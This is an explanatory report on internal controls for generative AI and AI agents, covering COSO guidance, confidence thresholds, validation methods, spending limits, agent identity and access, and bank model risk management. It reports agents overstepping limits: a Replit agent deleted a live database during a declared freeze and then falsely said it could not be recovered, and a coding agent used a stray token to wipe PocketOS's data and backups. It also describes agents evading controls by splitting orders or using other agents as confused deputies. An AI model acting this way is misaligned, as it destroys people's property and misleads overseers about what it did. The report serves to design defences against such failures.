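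COSO advises companies to consider first whether a task needs generative AI, because fixed rules or older machine learning may be more reliable. For example, a manufacturer that uses a language model to check whether two numbers are equal takes on a new risk for no benefit.

### Eight kinds of use

COSO groups AI uses by what the system does, because product names change too quickly to be a useful guide. The table lists COSO's eight capability types, each with an invented use at the manufacturer and one control that COSO suggests.

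| Capability type | Use at the manufacturer | A suggested control |
|---|---|---|
| Data extraction | Read amounts from suppliers' PDFs | A person reviews fields with low confidence |
| Data transformation | Convert suppliers' product codes into the company's own | Staff compare the data before and after conversion |
| Transaction processing and reconciliation | Match payments to invoices | The system posts a match only above a tested threshold |
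| Workflow orchestration | Send a disputed invoice to the right department | Staff simulate routing changes before they go live |
| Judgement and forecasting | Forecast spending on parts | Staff compare forecasts with actual results |
| Monitoring | Search for duplicate payments | Rules that silence an alert expire after a set time |
| Knowledge retrieval and summarisation | Summarise a supplier's contract | Staff check that the sources are complete and current |
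| Human–AI collaboration | Help a buyer to draft an email | A person verifies the text before it enters official records |

One product may have several of these capabilities. KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026), an accounting firm's summary, warns that a company that assesses each capability separately can miss faults in the handoffs between them. For example, the extraction step might correctly read an amount in euros, but the matching step might then treat it as dollars.

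### The inventory and its owners

COSO sets out six steps. A company sets up a governance structure, lists its AI uses, assesses their risks, designs controls, puts them into practice and monitors the results. It then repeats the steps, because the systems and the business will have changed.

The later steps depend on the AI inventory, which lists each system or use with its owner, purpose, data sources, model, importance and links to other systems. A sample entry from COSO, for invoice extraction, lists the data source as suppliers' PDFs, the model as GPT-4o and the importance as moderately critical.

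The sample entry lists the owner as "AP Ops", the accounts payable operations team. This is weaker than COSO's advice that every AI tool should have a named owner with the authority to change it. If a supplier's update breaks the system at month-end, one person must be able to switch it off without calling a meeting.

Inventories soon go out of date. COSO recommends periodic scans or surveys to find shadow AI, but these won't find everything. The manufacturer could also compare its inventory with its software bills and employees' expense claims, and ask its existing suppliers what AI features they have added since the last review.

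### A reconciliation agent with a threshold

Many AI systems can attach a confidence score to an output. A company can set a threshold, let outputs above it go through automatically, and send the rest to an exception queue, where a person decides. For example, COSO describes a reconciliation agent that posts a match to the accounts only if its confidence exceeds a validated threshold and the match breaks no policy. Everything else goes to the queue, with enough context for a reviewer to judge it.

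Suppose the manufacturer uses such an agent to match 20,000 payments a year to invoices, and 400 of its proposed matches (2%) are wrong. In this invented example, errors become rarer as confidence rises, as a company would hope.

| Agent's confidence | Proposed matches | Wrong matches | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% or more | 12,000 | 12 | 0.1% |
| 95% to 99% | 4,000 | 40 | 1% |
| 90% to 95% | 2,000 | 60 | 3% |
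| 80% to 90% | 1,200 | 120 | 10% |
| Below 80% | 800 | 168 | 21% |

A clerk takes five minutes to review each match in the queue and catches half of the wrong ones. The next table shows the annual results at different thresholds.

| Threshold | Automatic postings | Clerk's hours | Errors nobody reviews | Errors the clerk misses | Total errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 12,000 | 667 | 12 | 194 | 206 |
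| 95% | 16,000 | 333 | 52 | 174 | 226 |
| 90% | 18,000 | 167 | 112 | 144 | 256 |
| 80% | 19,200 | 67 | 232 | 84 | 316 |

Each increase in the threshold costs more than the last and prevents fewer errors. If an hour of the clerk's time costs $40, raising the threshold from 80% to 90% costs $4,000 a year and prevents 60 errors, or about $67 per error. Going from 90% to 95% costs about $222 per error, and going from 95% to 99% costs about $667. If a wrong match costs $300 on average to find and correct later, the manufacturer should stop at 95%. It might still choose 99% for payments above $50,000, where a mistake could cost far more than the average.

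At the 95% threshold, the clerk looked at and missed 174 of the 226 remaining errors. If the clerk caught 80% of errors instead of half, about 122 would remain. Better review of the queue would therefore help the manufacturer more than the strictest threshold in the table.

COSO warns of "threshold creep", in which a company gradually automates more than it should. Suppose a supervisor lowers the posting threshold from 95% to 90% to clear a long month-end queue, then to 80% a few months later. Each change shortens the queue, but the number of errors that nobody reviews rises from 52 to 232 a year. COSO suggests that more than one person should approve any change to the threshold, and that staff should then check a sample of the results. It also suggests keeping a threshold register, where an auditor could see both changes.

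*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a theoretical paper, proposes a stricter procedure in which a company chooses the threshold using one set of documents, tests it on another, and never relaxes it after seeing the errors. The company would also limit the queue to what its reviewers can handle. Suppose the manufacturer will accept no more than 50 unreviewed errors a year and has 400 hours for review. A 99% threshold needs 667 hours, and a 95% threshold lets through 52 errors. None of the four thresholds in the table meets both limits, so unless one in between does, the agent shouldn't post anything by itself.

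### When the confidence score is wrong

These calculations assume that the agent is less confident when it is wrong. If instead 2% of its matches were wrong at every level of confidence, 320 of its 400 errors would go through unreviewed at the 95% threshold. The clerk would find 40 of the 80 in the queue, leaving 360 errors after the same 333 hours of work.

AI models' confidence scores can be only slightly better than chance at distinguishing correct outputs from errors. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Singaporean bank OCBC, tested two models on real invoices, synthetic invoices and advertising order forms. When a correct reading and an incorrect one were picked at random, the correct one had the higher score between 55% and 74% of the time, compared with 50% for a useless score. With errors limited to 10% of automatically approved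 fields, the bank could use the scores to approve at most 7% of all fields automatically, and in some tests only 0.1%.

The researchers then built a better score from other evidence: whether the text was legible, whether the value appeared where similar documents had it, whether the numbers added up, and whether a second model gave the same answer. The new score could clear 49% to 72% of fields within the same 10% error limit, and 28% to 68% within a 5% limit, with real invoices at the bottom of both ranges. This is a large improvement, but even 5% would be far too many errors for a payment system. In the manufacturer's example, a 95% threshold lets through errors in only about 0.3% of automatic postings.

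Asking the same model again is a poor way to check its answer. Jin and colleagues asked each model the same question five times and used the agreement between its answers as a measure of confidence. This worked no better than using the model's stated confidence, because the models often repeated the same mistake.

Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, had more success reading each invoice in two different ways. One prompt asked the model, GPT-4o, for the value of a particular field, and the other asked it to list whatever it found on the page. Disagreement between the two was a useful warning of errors. Kumar combined it with other signals, such as scan quality, to score each field. Fields in the top band of scores were 99.1% accurate, although the model got 26% of all fields wrong. Kumar works for a software vendor and the test covered only 267 fields, so the 99.1% figure is promising but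 not yet reliable.

Models also differ in how well they judge their own answers. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state their confidence. Five scored worse than random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% every time. The best two did about as well as the one human volunteer. Newer models are now available, but the worst performer was among the newest tested, so a company can't assume that an upgraded model will score better.

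A supplier's default threshold is therefore of little use until the company has tested it on its own documents. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026) describes an insurance prototype with a default of 0.7, and sensibly recommends regular audits against samples that experts have checked. Some cases should also go to a person whatever their score. In one of COSO's examples, a system misread the unfamiliar wording in a supplier's new contract template as "no discount", so the company began flagging all new templates. The manufacturer could do the same for invoices with a new bank account.

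### Control over prompts, data and settings

A generative system's behaviour depends on its model, its prompt (the written instructions), the documents it can look up and its settings. Employees can change some of these in seconds without writing code. If someone at the manufacturer adds "ignore freight charges" to the prompt because one supplier lists freight separately, the system may ignore freight on every supplier's invoices.

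COSO wants companies to control prompts and data connections as carefully as other important system settings. Each change needs a version number, a documented approval and a plan for reversing it. COSO also suggests testing new versions alongside the old one.

The manufacturer has less control over a supplier's updates to a rented model. COSO suggests requiring suppliers to give notice of changes, or verifying the changes independently. The manufacturer should also ask to keep access to the old version for a few months, because otherwise it may be unable to go back to it.

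COSO extends segregation of duties by separating the people who configure an AI system from those who approve or review its outputs. In a manual process, a dishonest manager has to approve every false invoice, but a manager who can edit the AI system's prompt or lower its approval threshold could get hundreds through without signing any. Setting that threshold in effect approves thousands of future transactions, so it needs at least as much protection as a single large payment.

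Logs make mistakes easier to trace and reverse. For uses with a significant impact, COSO recommends keeping an AI "bill of materials" with enough detail for an investigation, including prompts, outputs, the model version, settings and any added tools. If the faulty freight instruction was live for five working days, a log of prompt versions would let the manufacturer recheck only the roughly 400 invoices processed in that time, when it might otherwise have to search all 20,000 from the year.

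A log of inputs and outputs doesn't prove that the outputs were right. KPMG points out that confidence scores, accuracy dashboards and logs need validation themselves. Detailed logs also contain contracts and personal data, so a company has to restrict who can read them and decide when to delete them. COSO says that documentation should be proportionate and that its aim is "traceability, not paperwork".

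### Repeated tests and the decision to roll back

COSO recommends testing AI performance before and after launch, and periodically from then on. The manufacturer could keep a set of 500 old invoices, including blurred scans, credit notes and invoices in foreign currencies, with answers that people have verified. Whenever the prompt or the model changes, staff would run the old and new versions on this set. They would only need to examine the invoices on which the versions disagree, because they already know how the old version performed.

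The manufacturer should also decide in advance what result would make it restore the previous version. COSO calls for explicit triggers and gives the example of a company that retrains or rolls back a forecasting model after the forecasts miss by too much in two consecutive periods. Without a fixed trigger, a manager with a deadline will be tempted to wait for more evidence.

To set a rollback trigger for the reconciliation agent, a company could have staff check 200 random automatic postings each month and restore the agent's previous version if they find at least three errors. At the 95% threshold, about 0.3% of automatic postings are wrong. If that rate holds, the rule gives a false alarm in about 3% of months. If the rate rises to 3%, each monthly check has about a 94% chance of triggering the rollback, provided staff spot every error in the sample. The checks take about 200 hours a year,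 compared with 333 for the queue, so a company that budgets only for the queue will seriously underestimate the cost of the system.

COSO's case "The Disappearing Clause" shows why a good average accuracy score isn't enough reason to rely on an AI tool. A global legal team used generative AI to find "termination for convenience" clauses, which let a party end a contract even if the other party has done nothing wrong. The tool was accurate on clean PDFs but much less accurate on scanned faxes. The team added software to identify the type of document, sent faxes with low-confidence results to people, and required reviewers to confirm the tool's findings before anyone made a legal decision. Later, a quarterly check showed that a supplier's update to the text-recognition software had made the results worse, and the team restored the old version within 24 hours.

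COSO doesn't give the tool's accuracy, but invented figures show how an average could hide the problem. If 95% of contracts are clean PDFs and the rest are faxes, a tool that is right on 99% of the PDFs but only 60% of the faxes still scores 97% overall. The rollback was fast, but with quarterly checks the faulty update could already have been in use for almost three months. Monthly checks, or a test triggered by each update, would have shortened that period.

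Controls that predate AI can also catch its errors. In another of COSO's cases, a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, and an AI system stopped recording the expense in the months without an invoice. The accountants found the omission in their usual month-end comparison of actual and expected figures. A company that drops such comparisons because AI now prepares the accounts may lose its best chance of catching such errors.

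### Relying on the output or repeating the work

For financial reporting, COSO distinguishes between relying on an AI output and using it as a suggestion. Managers rely on an output when they use it as part of their evidence that a control works. In COSO's example, an AI system matches accounting entries to supporting documents, and a manager approves them after looking only at the system's results. COSO does not count it as reliance if the system only suggests the matches and the control owner repeats all or a sample of the matching and documents the review.

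What an auditor has to test depends on whether the company relies on the AI's output. If an accountant repeats every match from the original documents, the auditor can examine the accountant's competence and records, as with any manual control, and how the AI produced its suggestions matters much less. If the manager relies on the AI, the auditor needs evidence about the system. COSO lists the documented prompt, settings and model version, a clear reason for the choice of samples, a record of how staff resolved exceptions, and enough stored evidence to support the control.

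Avoiding reliance on AI output can use up most of the time that AI saves. At five minutes each, repeating all 20,000 matches would take the manufacturer about 1,667 hours a year. Under COSO's definition, a company can also repeat only a sample, but if an accountant repeats 60 matches, the AI output is still the main evidence for the other 19,940. The sample may support a conclusion about the system's overall error rate, but it doesn't make those other matches independent of the AI. An auditor could reasonably ask how the company chose the 60 matches and what error rate the sample can rule out.

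An accountant who repeats the AI's work as a check should match the payment to the invoice before seeing the AI's suggestion, because reviewers tend to stay close to an answer they have already seen.

COSO calls this a working definition, and practice is still developing. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* advises managers to agree early with their internal and external auditors on what evidence will be sufficient. This is sensible because a company can't later produce a prompt version it didn't save.

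### Five ways to validate an output

COSO lists five methods of validation and expects companies to combine them according to the risk. Each has a different weakness.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | People repeat the work or check a sample | Slow, and reviewers may defer to the AI |
| Performance testing | Staff run the system on cases with known answers | Says little about cases unlike those in the test |
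| Multi-model validation | Software compares the output with another model or a fixed calculation | Models may make the same mistake |
| Data analytics monitoring | Software looks for unusual results or gradual changes | An error that was there from the start looks normal |
| Third-party validation | An outside expert reviews or certifies the system | May not cover the company's own prompts and documents |

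Comparing models is tempting because it is quick and doesn't need another employee. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences related to each other, for example whether one contradicted the other. Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If *k* models make errors with an average correlation of *r*, the number of effectively independent votes is:

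*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

In the main test, the correlation *r* was 0.39, so nine models were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise the total above about 2.6. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. The test somewhat overstates the problem for invoices, because people disagreed about many of the sentences, whereas an invoice usually has one correct total. The models also date from 2024 and 2025.

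Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and others, 2025), a study of more than 350 models, found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that different kinds of AI judges from different vendors tended to be wrong in the same places, even when the researchers used the vendors' higher-tier models.

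A second model can still improve the checks. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the problems found in two reviews overlapped by 52% when the same model did both, and by 37% to 46% when different models did them. In Jin and colleagues' tests, a second model raised the share of real invoice fields that could go through at the 10% limit from about 40% to 49%. Companies therefore have good reason to send an invoice to the queue when two models disagree, but much less reason to skip other checks when they agree.

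Checking outputs against a fixed calculation or an outside record is more independent. For example, the manufacturer can check that the net amount plus tax equals the total, or compare its records with a supplier's monthly statement. However, Jin and colleagues found that rules like the tax check added little in their tests, because most of the wrong values looked valid. If the software reads the invoice date as the due date, the result is still a valid date.

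### The limits of COSO's guidance, and two alternatives

COSO's guidance is voluntary. KPMG stresses that the guidance neither updates the 2013 framework nor lists every risk and control, and Deloitte advises against treating it as "a prescriptive rulebook". But a listed American company still has to evaluate its financial controls against a recognised framework, so the guidance will probably influence auditors. That influence creates a danger that companies will copy its sample controls and treat them as a checklist.

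The larger weakness is the lack of evidence. COSO describes its detailed examples as "illustrative, not exhaustive", and its three longer cases don't name the companies or give error rates before and after the new controls. It also claims, without giving data, that its templates can cut implementation from months to weeks. Its advice on approvals, separation of duties and records rests on long experience with other systems. These cases don't show how many AI errors the recommended controls would prevent, so companies need to measure that themselves.

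Two alternatives cover AI more broadly. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system. An unsigned online guide, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, describes the standard as the certifiable complement to the framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's framework is voluntary and has four functions, which are govern, map, measure and manage. On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft of version 2.0 under a new name, the SI Risk Management Framework, after the federal government's term "super intelligence". In August it had published a draft method to help organisations design their own AI tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). An ISO certificate may reassure customers that a company manages AI systematically, but it doesn't show whether 95%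 is the right threshold for matching payments. COSO's guidance is closer to that kind of decision and to the evidence that financial auditors want, so the manufacturer would do best to start there and use NIST's framework to look for harms outside its accounts.

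## Which controls do AI agents need?

If the manufacturer's reconciliation agent posts a wrong match, an accountant can correct it at month-end. A purchasing agent's mistakes can be harder to undo. If it orders 800 pump parts when the plant needs 80, the supplier may ship them before anyone at the company reads the order. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) points out that people can review, correct or discard text, whereas an action can move money, expose data or create an obligation. The important controls on an agent therefore have to work before its action takes effect, because a log that reveals a missing approval a day after a payment won't bring the money back. In Sure's example, a finance agent may prepare a $75,000 payment, but the instruction must not go out until the payment has the approvals it needs.

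### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was testing an AI agent from Replit, a service that builds software from plain-language descriptions. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes. The agent still deleted a live database containing records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported. It then wrongly reported that the data was unrecoverable. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), Lemkin found that the rollback function worked.

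The freeze seems to have been only an instruction to the agent, with nothing in the software to enforce it. Lemkin complained that users had no way to enforce a freeze, and that the agent broke this one again seconds later. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and announced better rollback, a planning-only mode, and automatic separation of test and live databases. According to Replit's documentation, the agent now works on a development database and the published app uses another. Separating the databases is a much better control than a freeze because it works even when the agent ignores its instructions.

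### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has published some of the most detailed official guidance on agents. It launched its framework on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's ministry statement *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and expanded it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. In the current version, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), IMDA asks companies to limit the risks before they deploy an agent, make people meaningfully accountable for it, build in technical controls, and prepare the people who will use it. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The framework covers any business, unlike the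 guidelines from Singapore's financial regulator.

IMDA distinguishes between the actions an agent can take and its autonomy, which is its freedom to decide how to reach a goal. An agent that plans its own work can do little harm if it can only read the supplier list. But an agent that can pay anyone could do a great deal of harm, even when following a fixed procedure. Most companies will find it easier to restrict an agent's actions than to predict its decisions.

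In the framework's case studies, companies describe their own systems, some of which they sell. The studies don't compare failure rates with and without the controls. Better data is hard to find. Reid and colleagues note that the public record is mainly dramatic failures, because companies rarely publish the subtler ones they find internally. The case for the controls below therefore rests on a few incidents and on long experience of controlling people's access to computer systems.

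### Identity, access and credentials

Each agent needs its own identity in the company's systems. If several agents share an account, or if an agent uses a buyer's login, the company can't tell who or what placed an order. IMDA recommends issuing identities from a central system, linking each one to someone accountable, and recording whether the agent acted independently or for a particular user. Reid and colleagues would also give separate identities to copies of the same agent. If the manufacturer runs five copies of a purchasing agent and one goes wrong, staff can then stop that copy and trace its orders.

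An agent should also have only the access its task requires. A purchasing agent has to read stock levels and the list of approved suppliers, and to create orders. It doesn't need to add suppliers, change their bank details or approve their invoices. IMDA suggests that people should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

Agents can get around these restrictions by sending requests to other agents, a problem that security specialists call the "confused deputy". Suppose the purchasing agent can't change bank details but can send requests to an agent that maintains supplier records. If the second agent doesn't check whether requests are legitimate, the purchasing agent can use it to change the details. Reid and colleagues recommend checking authority again at every sensitive step and passing on narrower permissions at each handoff.

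The credentials that agents use to log in, such as passwords and digital tokens, should expire quickly. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which provides software to car rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Abdelwahab, writing for PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway, explains that the agent had found a long-lived token on disk. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* adds that such tokens had broad permissions, which let the agent reach beyond its test environment.

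The agent could not have used an expired token, but expiry offers no protection while a token is valid, and no practical expiry time is shorter than nine seconds. The token therefore also needed narrower permissions.

### Spending limits outside the agent

A spending limit is safer in the ordering system than in an agent's prompt. If a company writes "never spend more than $20,000 a day" in the prompt, the limit depends on the agent following the instruction and adding up its orders correctly. The ordering system can instead keep the total and reject any order that would take the total over the limit. IMDA generally prefers such fixed limits to instructions. One of its examples is a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets a maximum for the total bank transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware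 then blocks anything outside the authorised limits.

Suppose the pump manufacturer lets an agent order routine supplies such as gloves and filters. It normally places 20 orders a day averaging $400, or $8,000 in total, with 40 suppliers. The ordering system enforces four rules:

- No single order can exceed $2,000.
- All orders together can't exceed $20,000 in any 24 hours.
- Orders from one supplier can't exceed $4,000 in any seven days.
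- The agent can order only from approved suppliers, and it can't change the list.

One day the plant needs $9,000 of filters. The system rejects a single order for that amount, so the agent places five orders of $1,800 instead. It can do this without intending to cheat, because splitting the order is another way to complete the task. The daily limit of $20,000 doesn't block the orders, since they bring the day's usual $8,000 to only $17,000. But if the agent has bought nothing else from that supplier during the week, the supplier limit blocks the third order, which would bring the week's total to $5,400. A buyer can then decide whether the plant needs the filters.

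The difference is much larger if a fault makes the agent repeat the $1,800 order every ten seconds for an hour. The table is for an agent that has placed no other orders that week.

| Limits in force | Orders accepted | Amount spent |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 per order | 360 | $648,000 |
| The order limit and $20,000 per 24 hours | 11 | $19,800 |
| Both of these and $4,000 per supplier per week | 2 | $3,600 |

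The agent could still get around all four rules by placing six orders of $1,500, two with each of three suppliers. To catch this, the ordering system would also have to add up orders for the same item across suppliers.

The largest possible loss depends on how long the fault lasts before anyone intervenes. If the agent spreads its orders across many suppliers, the daily limit is the one that caps its total spending. Suppose the fault starts at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody notices until 8 a.m. on Monday, 62 hours later. The agent can spend $20,000 immediately, and the same amount again after 24 hours and after 48, for a total of $60,000. If the limit reset at midnight instead, the agent could spend $20,000 on each of the four days from Friday to Monday, for a total of $80,000. If the system accepted orders only during working hours, the agent could spend nothing before staff returned.

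These figures assume that the goods are worthless and suppliers refuse to cancel, so the real loss would probably be smaller. They also assume only one agent is running. Five copies with separate limits could spend $300,000 over the same weekend, so the copies should share one set of limits. Knight Capital lost so much partly because it had no automatic limit on its total position.

The limits need not be permanent. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) proposes giving an agent more or less autonomy according to the measured quality of its decisions. The manufacturer could raise the daily limit after several months with few wrong orders, and have the system lower it when errors increase. But a good record on $400 glove orders would be weak evidence that the agent could buy machinery.

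### Approval for costly or irreversible steps

People who approve too many requests stop reading them, so a company should reserve approvals for steps where a mistake would be expensive or permanent. IMDA gives deleting data, sending communications and making payments as examples of irreversible steps. If a company required approval for all of these, someone would have to approve every email and payment, and would stop reading the requests. Elsewhere, IMDA mentions requiring approval only for payments above a preset amount, which is more practical. It also suggests approval for unusual choices, such as a delivery route twice as long as the median.

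The manufacturer might require approval when the purchasing agent places an order above $2,000, orders from a supplier for the first time, or buys goods that the supplier won't take back. If no approver is available, the system should refuse the order, as IMDA recommends, rather than let it through after a delay.

Dayos, which sells AI automation software, uses three levels of approval for an agent that handles the company's own IT requests. Dayos rated each type of request by how much harm a mistake would do, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it.

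| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve them without an engineer; a reviewer checks a selection every two weeks |
| 30% | Failed connections between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix for an engineer to approve |
| 10% | Security changes, updates to live systems | Nothing |

The idea is sound, but the first row shows how hard reversibility is to judge. Dayos considers everything in that row fully reversible. A company can cancel a password reset, but if the agent gave the new password to an impostor, that person could have copied confidential files before the next review. A company should therefore ask whether it can reverse an action's consequences as well as the action itself.

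### Complete logs

An agent's log should show what the agent did, under which identity and for whom, who approved it, and which versions of the model and prompt the agent used. It should also include blocked actions. A rejected $9,000 order followed by five accepted orders of $1,800 is a clear sign of splitting, but an auditor who sees only the accepted orders could easily miss it. IMDA says that nobody should be able to delete records of failures. The agent especially should not have access to edit its own log.

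When several agents share a task, each agent's log covers only part of the work. Reid and colleagues recommend recording every handoff between agents so that an investigator can reconstruct the whole sequence. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning, so a model's written reasoning is an incomplete audit record. For a purchasing agent, the ordering system's record of what it bought is better evidence.

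### A tested way to stop and reverse

Some agents create others and delegate work to them, and these can keep running after the first agent has shut down. Reid and colleagues recommend a stop command that reaches all of them, with time limits and a cap on their number in case the command fails. The company should also be able to cancel an agent's credentials, which works even if the agent doesn't respond to the command.

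Staff should practise stopping an AI agent on a test system and time how long it takes. If a purchasing agent places an order every ten seconds and staff need five minutes to stop it, it can attempt 30 more orders in that time.

Companies should also test whether they can reverse an agent's actions. PocketOS had backups, but they were on the same storage volume as the live data, so one command deleted both. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Railway later recovered the data. Before the incident, Railway delayed deletions by 48 hours when customers made them through its website, but not when software sent the command directly, as the agent did. It now applies the delay to both. Companies that let agents use their systems should look for similar gaps, because safeguards designed for people often exist only on the screens people use.

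A delay can also make other actions reversible. The manufacturer could hold each of the agent's orders for two hours before sending it to the supplier. This would give a buyer time to cancel, and the delay would rarely matter for glove orders. Once the supplier accepts an order, the manufacturer can no longer cancel it alone and may need the supplier's cooperation or a legal claim. Reid and colleagues point out that both are far slower than the agents.

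### A named person

Like any other AI tool, an agent needs a named owner who is responsible for it. Reid and colleagues think this responsibility should cover the agent's actions and limits, and the business process it carries out. For the purchasing agent, the obvious choice is the head of purchasing, who knows what the plant should be buying. That person needs regular figures on wrong and blocked orders, and the power to stop the agent. A second person should have to approve any increase in the spending limits. If the head of purchasing leaves, the company should appoint a new owner or switch the agent off.

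Other people can still have their own duties. In an example from IMDA, an agent that drafts reports at the consultancy PwC Singapore has an owner who is accountable for its responsible use. A risk team advises on controls, a technical team builds and monitors the agent, and specialists check each draft before anyone relies on it.

### Which human controls carry over?

Companies already limit employees' permissions, separate their duties, keep audit trails and check suppliers. Reid and colleagues argue that companies can extend these practices to agents instead of inventing replacements. But companies have to do this explicitly, as Amazon learned when it found that its two-person approval rule covered only human engineers.

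Supplier checks now have to cover the agents that suppliers provide. IMDA advises companies to ask whether the supplier gives each agent its own identity and logs its actions, and to restrict the agent's access to sensitive data if the supplier doesn't. The drug company MSD goes further and by default confines agents built into purchased software to that software.

A supplier may also use its own agent in a deal. Walmart already uses agents from Pactum to negotiate with suppliers within set limits, though people still represent the suppliers. Reid and colleagues warn that when both sides use agents, each may interpret a word such as "deadline" differently. If the manufacturer's agent treats the deadline as the day the parts arrive and the supplier's agent treats it as the day they leave the warehouse, the parts will be late even though both agents did what their owners wanted. The manufacturer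 can't inspect the supplier's agent, so the two companies need to agree on definitions in their contract.

With AI agents, firms can no longer assume that a supervisor has time to step in, so they have to rely more on limits and automatic blocks. They also can no longer assume that a manager can follow what colleagues say to each other, because messages between agents can be too numerous or too obscure. Reid and colleagues recommend that agents exchange forms with fixed fields instead of free text. In their example of the misbooked flight to Sydney, an empty field for the departure airport would have stopped the booking until someone filled it in.

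### Two agents on the same model

Segregation of duties is harder to extend to AI agents. Suppose one agent requests purchases and another approves them, each with its own identity and permissions. This separation still protects the company if a thief steals the first agent's credentials, because the thief can't approve purchases with them. But if both agents run on the same model, the second may repeat the first one's mistakes. A false instruction hidden in a supplier's document could also mislead both.

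Suppose a requesting agent places 5,000 orders a year and gets 1% of them, or 50, wrong. An independent approver that misses a fifth of these errors would let 10 through. If the approver instead shares the requester's misunderstanding in 60% of the cases and misses a fifth of the rest, it would let through 30 + 4 = 34. In both cases, the company's records would show two approvals for every order that went through.

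The company can measure this by planting wrong orders, as it would to test human reviewers. Some of these orders should be real mistakes made by the requesting agent. Errors that staff invent may be too easy to catch, because they aren't necessarily the ones this model tends to make and overlook.

Using a different model for approval should help, but it won't be enough if both agents rely on the same bad information. Reid and colleagues describe a public experiment in mid-2025 in which four agents, running on models from different companies, worked together to organise an event. One, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. Another, Claude Sonnet, created an empty file with the list's name, and the agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. They spent four days looking for the list, even though people repeatedly told them it wasn't real.

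An approving agent could make the same mistake with a purchase request. A request saying that the plant needs 800 parts is not evidence that the plant needs them. The approver should check the stock records and the plant's production schedule, and the requesting agent must not be able to edit either. For a large order, a buyer should call the plant.

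## How far does model risk management cover AI?

Banks had to check decisions made by machines long before anyone used AI agents. For decades they have used statistical models to score loan applicants, price complicated securities and flag payments that look like money laundering. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises America's national banks, gave its examiners guidance on credit scoring models as early as 1997.

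A loan officer can't check a model's score of 540 by rereading the application, because the score comes from patterns in thousands of earlier loans. Someone has to test the model itself. Banks developed model risk management to do this, and it is the closest companies have to a ready-made method for controlling AI. In the United States, however, the official guidance now leaves out generative AI and AI agents.

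### SR 11-7 and JPMorgan's spreadsheet

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued their first joint guidance on model risk management, known as SR 11-7, in April 2011. It defined a model as a quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into estimates. It also recognised that a model can do harm because it contains an error or because people misuse a sound one. The regulators expected banks to have people independent of the developers validate models, and to review each model at least once a year. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the third federal bank regulator, adopted the guidance in 2017.

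JPMorgan's "London Whale" losses came less than a year after the guidance. In January 2012 the bank's investment office adopted a new model to measure the risk of a large portfolio of credit derivatives. The model ran on spreadsheets that staff updated by copying and pasting, and one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. That made prices look less volatile than they were. JPMorgan's reviewers approved the model although they knew of some of its weaknesses, and the reported risk fell by about half. The portfolio lost about $6.2 billion that year.

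The traders' positions caused the loss, but the faulty model made those positions look safer. A careful validator would have found the error in the formula, so the case supports validating models, but it also shows that having a validation team is not enough reason to trust a bank.

### The method in SR 26-2

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Something now counts as a model only if it is complex and uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into numerical estimates. Simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no such theory behind them don't count. For example, the software that gives a loan applicant a score of 540 is a model, but the rule that refuses everyone below 600 is not. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes the new definition as narrower than the old one.

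How closely a bank should manage a model's risk depends largely on the model's materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the bank's decisions depend on the model's output, and the bank can often measure it in money. A model that values $20 billion of mortgages has high exposure. One that helps a bank meet a regulatory requirement on a small portfolio has low exposure, but the agencies generally consider its purpose riskier. A model that predicts queues in branches is probably immaterial, and the bank may do little more than list it and watch for changes in its use. For material models, the bank also considers inherent risk, which rises with complexity, poor data and the number of assumptions.

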